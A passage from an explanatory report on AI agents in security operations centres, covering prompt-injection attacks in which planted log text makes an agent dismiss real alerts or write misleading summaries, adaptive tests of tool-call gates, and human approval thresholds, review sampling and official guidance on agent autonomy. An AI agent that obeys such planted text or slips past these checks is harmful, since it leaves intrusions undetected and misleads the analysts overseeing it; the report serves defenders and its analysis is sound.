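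Developers have tested most of these designs only against fixed attacks, which is why the 12 earlier defences looked so strong. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds such tools, ran a small adaptive test of Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack text designed to get past Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The model was small and the adapted text may have been weak, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence.

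With the protection, the agent completed 27.1% of tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and each task required about 15 times as many language model calls. A SOC that accepted this loss would have to send many more cases to analysts.

### The alert that the agent should not have closed

All these designs control what the agent does to other systems, but an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed needs the agent to do nothing. If planted text convinces the agent that an alert is harmless, the agent doesn't request containment, so the gate has nothing to check. The gate also has nothing to check when the agent writes a misleading summary. Narisetty and colleagues point out that controls on actions don't protect against harm caused by the agent's text, and that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this problem.

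Test results can hide the gap. Agent-Lock's violation rate counts destructive or incorrect actions the agent carried out, so an agent that dismissed every adversarial case without acting would apparently score a perfect 0%. The Agent-Lock tests measured responses to clear threats separately, using 20 cases that contained no planted text. A SOC has to test real attacks and planted text together, as Pandey and Bhujang did, to find out whether an attacker can silence its agent.

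A SOC can treat closing an alert as a privileged action too. The agent would have to support the closure with evidence that the attacker could not have written, such as an approved change that explains an administrator's scan. This resembles the stricter standard for closing alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used. However, many harmless alerts have no such evidence, so an analyst would have to review them.

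Independent detectors can catch some of what the agent misses. Suppose planted text makes the agent dismiss 30% of attacks, and a detector that only counts logins misses 40%. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, both miss 12% of attacks (0.3 × 0.4). The benefit disappears if the agent can close the detector's alerts, because it can then dismiss the same 30% of attacks. A second language model that reads the same log is less independent than a detector that ignores text, since one planted sentence may mislead both models.

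Analysts can also review a sample of closed alerts. Suppose the agent closes 5,000 alerts a day, ten of them wrongly because of one intruder. A random sample of 100 takes about eight hours to review, at five minutes per alert, and has only an 18% chance of including any of the ten. Now suppose 500 of the closures relied on text that an outsider could have written, and these include all ten wrong ones. A random 100 of those 500 would have about an 89% chance of including at least one. Software can pick out those 500 only if it has recorded where each field came from.

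Reviewers need to see the original records, not just the agent's explanation, soon after the agent closes an alert. Analysts who check a sample the next morning may find the intrusion, but an attack run by an AI agent could have finished many hours earlier.

A SOC can prevent the model from closing the most serious alerts. Fixed rules could keep an alert open whenever someone touches a decoy, uses an administrator's account from an unfamiliar machine or switches off monitoring on a server. The model could still investigate and add an assessment, but only a person could close the alert. These rules cover only situations that someone anticipated, and they have to be narrow. If they applied to 3% of the 5,000 alerts, analysts would have to review 150 a day, which would take more than 12 hours. An attacker who learned the rules could also trigger them on purpose to add to that workload.

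## Which responses may run without human approval

The software around a defence agent can allow a request, refuse it or refer it to a person, but someone has to decide which requests to refer. Waiting for approval gives a real intruder more time, but acting at once sometimes cuts off a legitimate machine or account. The right choice depends on how likely and how harmful each mistake is.

### A threshold for acting alone

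Let p be the probability that the target is compromised. Let L be the loss that the SOC avoids by acting now rather than after approval, and C the cost of acting against a legitimate target. Acting now saves L with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so it is better on average if:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

If isolating a legitimate laptop does 10 units of harm, measured in pounds or hours of lost work, and isolating a compromised one without delay prevents 90, the software should act alone whenever the probability p that the laptop is compromised exceeds 10%. For a server whose isolation does 900 units of harm and prevents the same 90, the threshold is about 91%.

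The near certainty people tend to expect before software acts on its own is sensible for the server but far too strict for the laptop. At exactly the 10% threshold, nine out of ten isolated laptops would be legitimate, yet isolation would still prevent as much harm as it caused on average.

L covers only the damage done during the delay, so it depends on how quickly someone can approve the response. If damage accumulates at a steady rate and an analyst answers in 3 minutes instead of 15, L falls from 90 to 18 and the laptop's threshold rises to 36%. A SOC with analysts on shift all night therefore has less reason to automate. If an intruder on the server is minutes away from an administrator's account, L might rise to 2,700, which would lower the server's threshold to 25%.

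L has to be estimated before an attack happens, but a rough guess is often enough. For the laptop, halving L raises the threshold only to 18%, and doubling L lowers it only to 5%. The estimate of p needs more care, because a model's stated confidence may not match how often it is right. A SOC can test this on its own closed cases by checking whether about 80% of the alerts the software rated at 80% turned out to be attacks.

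### When the attacker influences the numbers

The rule works well against accidents, but an attacker can influence both p and C.

Suppose 1% of the laptops that raise a certain alert are compromised. A further sign appears on half of the compromised laptops and 1% of the legitimate ones, so it is 50 times as common on compromised machines. When the software detects this sign, it raises its estimate that the laptop is compromised from 1% to about 34% and isolates it. An attacker who learns this plants the sign on legitimate laptops until 10% of them show it. The sign is now only five times as common on compromised machines, and the true probability is about 5%, below the threshold for isolation. The software still calculates 34% because it was trained on data from before the attacker interfered.

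A cover story that the model believes has the opposite effect, because it can push p below the threshold while the theft continues.

The p that triggers or prevents an automatic response should therefore rest on evidence the attacker could not have written. Nguyen's gate requires the same of evidence for the target of a response. Text an outsider could have written can still be a reason to investigate. Even a machine's own records become doubtful once an intruder has administrator rights on it.

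An attacker can also look for targets with a high C. Suppose a company has 99 laptops that cost 10 each to isolate and one server that costs 900. The average cost is 18.9, which gives a threshold of 17%. Software that used this average would isolate the server at a probability of 20%, although the server's own threshold is 91%. Random errors would seldom affect the server, but an attacker would choose it every time. The organisation therefore has to set C for each target, using its own register instead of the model's description.

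Targets need to be judged together as well as individually. In Enriquez's test, p was high for each of the 18 disabled accounts. But disabling all of them does more harm than inconveniencing 18 people, because it leaves nobody who can repair the network.

Repeated actions therefore need a shared limit, for example five isolations an hour across the company, after which a person decides. If wrongly isolating a laptop does 10 units of damage, this limit caps the damage from wrong isolations at 50 units an hour. All agents and playbooks must count towards the same limit, because an attacker could otherwise use up each one's limit separately.

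### Making mistakes cheaper

An outage usually costs more the longer it lasts, so C depends on how quickly the SOC can reverse a wrong action. If isolating the server costs 15 a minute and the SOC takes an hour to notice and undo the mistake, C is 900. The software could instead isolate the server only until an analyst reviews the case. If that takes 15 minutes, C falls to 225 and the threshold falls from 91% to 71%.

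| Action | C | L | Software acts alone if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Isolate the server for an hour | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| Isolate the server until an analyst decides | 225 | 90 | 71% |
| Isolate the server for an hour, intruder close to an administrator's account | 900 | 2,700 | 25% |

With a temporary hold, the software starts containment immediately and the analyst decides whether to continue it, so the intruder gains nothing from the delay. The hold has to last until someone answers. If it expires after five minutes and the analyst needs 15, the intruder has ten minutes to carry on. However, a hold with no expiry causes a long outage if the request is forgotten.

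Narrower actions also lower C. Making a user reauthenticate is less disruptive than disabling the account, and blocking one connection is less disruptive than isolating the machine. But narrower actions may also be easier for an intruder to bypass, which lowers L.

An action that is easy to reverse can still cause harm that cannot be undone. An administrator can reconnect a hospital's network in seconds, but the disconnection may already have delayed treatment. In Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs asks for "tested rollback", meaning that the organisation has practised undoing an action before it lets software take it. An attacker who triggers a 15-minute isolation four times an hour can also keep a system continuously offline, so the shared limit should count minutes of isolation as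 well as the number of actions.

### What an approval adds

The threshold assumes that an analyst always makes the right decision when asked. Let a be the share of wrong requests that the analyst approves anyway. Waiting then prevents only the remaining share of wrong actions, and the rule becomes:

p > (1 − a)C / ((1 − a)C + L)

For the server isolated for an hour, the threshold is 91% with a perfect analyst, 83% with one who approves half of the wrong requests, and 50% with one who approves 90% of them. The threshold falls because careless approval delays the response and prevents few wrong isolations, not because the software deserves more trust. The SOC should therefore either improve the approval or take the action away from the agent.

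Fatigue is one reason for careless approvals. If an agent makes 120 requests a day and each needs five minutes of review, reviewing them all would take ten hours. An analyst with two hours to spare can give each request only one minute. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), from Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC, describes a related problem in which teams that face many false alarms develop "alert fatigue" and miss real events or respond late. It also warns that teams can come to rely on a platform's alerts, which is dangerous when the platform fails to raise one during an attack.

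Reliance on the agent can turn into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Automation bias is easy to confuse with fatigue because both lead to quick approvals, but they need different remedies. Fewer requests help a tired analyst, while an analyst who trusts the agent too much may need practice cases in which the agent is wrong.

Neither remedy helps if the analyst sees only a summary corrupted by planted text, because the approval is then not an independent check. The approval screen should therefore show the original records, who could have written each field, and the register's entry for the target. Ideally, ordinary software assembles this screen without using the model.

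### Faster decisions and better ones

Approvals are more useful if AI helps analysts to decide well, but vendors mostly quote figures about speed. Google, for example, claims that its agent is about thirty times as fast as an analyst. In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act if limits* (2026), Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology company Dariel, estimates from experience that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before making a judgement. Neither figure measures how often the judgement is right.

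Speed can increase the number of mistakes even if each decision is only slightly worse. For example, an analyst who takes 30 minutes per case and gets 5% wrong would handle 16 cases in an eight-hour day and make an average of 0.8 errors. If the same analyst used an AI, took five minutes per case and got 10% wrong, they would handle 96 cases and make an average of 9.6 errors. This may still be an improvement if nobody would otherwise have looked at the other 80 cases, but measuring time alone cannot show whether it is.

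To measure speed and accuracy separately, researchers could give analysts similar cases with and without the AI's recommendation, and make some recommendations wrong on purpose. The researchers would record the time per case, the wrong containments analysts approved and the real attacks they dismissed. The errors on the deliberately wrong recommendations would give an estimate of a. A SOC could run a small version on its own staff, and would learn more from it than from a vendor's average.

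### How far different experts would go

Advocates of machine-speed response argue that L is sometimes enormous and builds up before anyone can read a request. An electricity grid, for example, may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026). Yossi Karadi, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, expects that defence systems will have to decide too fast for humans to be involved in every action, according to Arutz Sheva's *ראש מערך הסייבר מזהיר מהבינה המלאכותית* (October 2026, in Hebrew).

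The substation example is convincing, but it supports using fixed rules more than language models. Google's agent takes 60 seconds on average to investigate, which is tens of thousands of times too slow for a deadline in milliseconds. Engineers have to choose such fast responses in advance, so people still make the decision.

In the NCSC's September 2026 article *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the British agency, argues that cyber defence needs human judgement. Martin (2026) summarises his argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the malware connects back to its owner. Defensive work often has no such signal, and it takes place on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the outage the defenders wanted to prevent. He therefore argues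 that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence.

Krell thinks this overstates the attackers' freedom, because they also have to supervise their agents. An agent that hits the wrong target or reveals who runs it can get its operator arrested. A defender whose agent breaks the company's remote access risks an outage review, discipline or a lawsuit. He thinks better preparation can reduce the defenders' part of the problem.

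Slankamenac objects to requiring approval at every step because it brings back the delay that automation was meant to remove. He would grade actions by their consequences. The agent could gather evidence or isolate one endpoint with little or no approval. It would have less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, affect more of the network or change who has access to what, and some actions would be off limits. Krell would similarly approve whole classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance and keep human approval for changes with broad or uncertain effects.

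Slankamenac suggests that company leaders might accept that 1% or 2% of automatic actions are wrong and must be reversed by hand. Under the threshold rule, however, one error rate cannot suit every action. Requiring 98% certainty makes sense when a wrong action does 49 times as much harm as the delay. For the laptop in the example, that requirement would make the software wait in many cases where acting is better on average. If interrupting a system would do 200 times as much harm as the delay, 98% is not enough. A low error rate also has a benefit that the rule leaves out, since employees who keep losing access to their machines may press the company to switch the automation off.

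These positions overlap. Karadi bases his argument on speed, but he also proposes four levels of action: those a state can delegate fully, those allowed only within preset limits, those that require human approval, and those with irreversible national consequences, which no autonomous system may take. He warns that wrongly isolating infrastructure could shut down an electricity network or a hospital. Chismon accepts that some defensive actions are suitable for automation.

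The main disagreement is about whether anyone can know C in advance. Grading assumes an organisation can sort its actions by consequence before an incident. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Chismon wants more research on how to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk. For example, AI might analyse traffic logs to show conclusively that the organisation knows every route its clients use to connect. Without such proof, a SOC may block an address that looks unimportant and discover that a customer's payments depended on it. His doubt is a good reason to begin by automating actions on single laptops, where a mistake affects one person, but not to require approval for everything.

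### Official guidance up to December 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) is the most detailed official advice on agents. The Australian agency wrote it with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced it on 1 May. It covers AI agents in general, not just those used in SOCs.

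The agencies want organisations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without human approval. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. They should classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The agencies list system resets and the deletion of critical records among the actions that need a checkpoint, and would hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. Organisations should increase an agent's autonomy in stages and reduce it after failures.

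Other parts of the advice fit a SOC less well. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A defence agent that reads employees' emails and can disable accounts does not meet that description, so a literal reading would rule out much of what vendors now sell. The agencies also recommend that agents stop and escalate when they are uncertain. This prevents false containment, but it leaves an intruder connected while the agent waits for a reply. For reversible actions that cause little disruption, a reasonable compromise would be to let the agent impose a temporary hold until a human decides.

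The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on decisions with moderate stakes, and adding a person's approval when the stakes are high. This agreement is worth little if every check uses the same evidence, as when a second model reads the same log.

The 2025 guidance on SIEM and SOAR platforms covers automated response, although it concerns playbooks and not language models. ASD's ACSC and its partners, which include American agencies (CISA, *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation*), recognise that automation can match the speed of attackers who use automated techniques. They also warn that a badly configured platform may mistake normal behaviour for an incident, isolate it and disrupt services. They consider SOAR platforms usually unsuitable for organisations that lack either an established SIEM or an experienced security team. Those are often the organisations with nobody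 on duty at night, where L is highest, but they are also the least able to estimate p and C.

According to the same guidance, a platform needs at least several weeks to learn what normal activity looks like, and it may learn to treat an intrusion as normal if the intruder is already in the network during that period. An automated response based on that baseline would ignore the intruder and might contain users whose behaviour differs from it.

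Britain's NCSC added interim advice on agents in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice recommends isolated test environments, human oversight and tightly controlled access, among other measures, and that formal guidance will replace it. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, says the NCSC wants organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs. He uses "human in the loop" for agents that only suggest, "on the loop" for agents that act with a person approving each step, and "out of the loop" for agents that act alone. The joint guidance from May uses "human in the loop" for approval checkpoints, which Heaton would call "on the loop". Because readers may understand these labels differently, a SOC's policy should name each action and its approver.

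Chismon's September article offers a framework for judging the risk of an automated defensive action. Martin lists its five criteria as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. All five help to estimate C or its uncertainty, but none directly measures L, so a SOC that used only these criteria might leave too many urgent decisions waiting for a person.

The lowest-risk tasks under this framework often involve advising a person instead of changing a system, according to ITPro. They carry little risk of false containment, but a corrupted summary can still lead that person to miss an attack.

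In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has released a preliminary draft of a "Cyber AI Profile", which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. AI-enabled cyber defence is one of the draft's three focus areas, and a NIST presentation on the profile lists automated incident response among the opportunities. NIST has closed the public comment period, according to its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*. The lawyers Farmer and Abutouq read the draft as advising organisations to name a human owner for an AI system's actions and to define who approves AI-assisted defence. Following that advice would establish who is responsible if a system is wrongly isolated, but each organisation would still have to choose which actions need approval.

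The NCSC's advice of 24 November responds to criminals' use of automated attack tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the agency expects agentic defence to become the best answer to such attacks, but thinks programmes need time to mature. The NCSC is itself building an agentic system, Cyber Shield, to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. For now it recommends basic protection first, along with decoys. Contact with a decoy could trigger a short hold on one machine without a language model interpreting anything.
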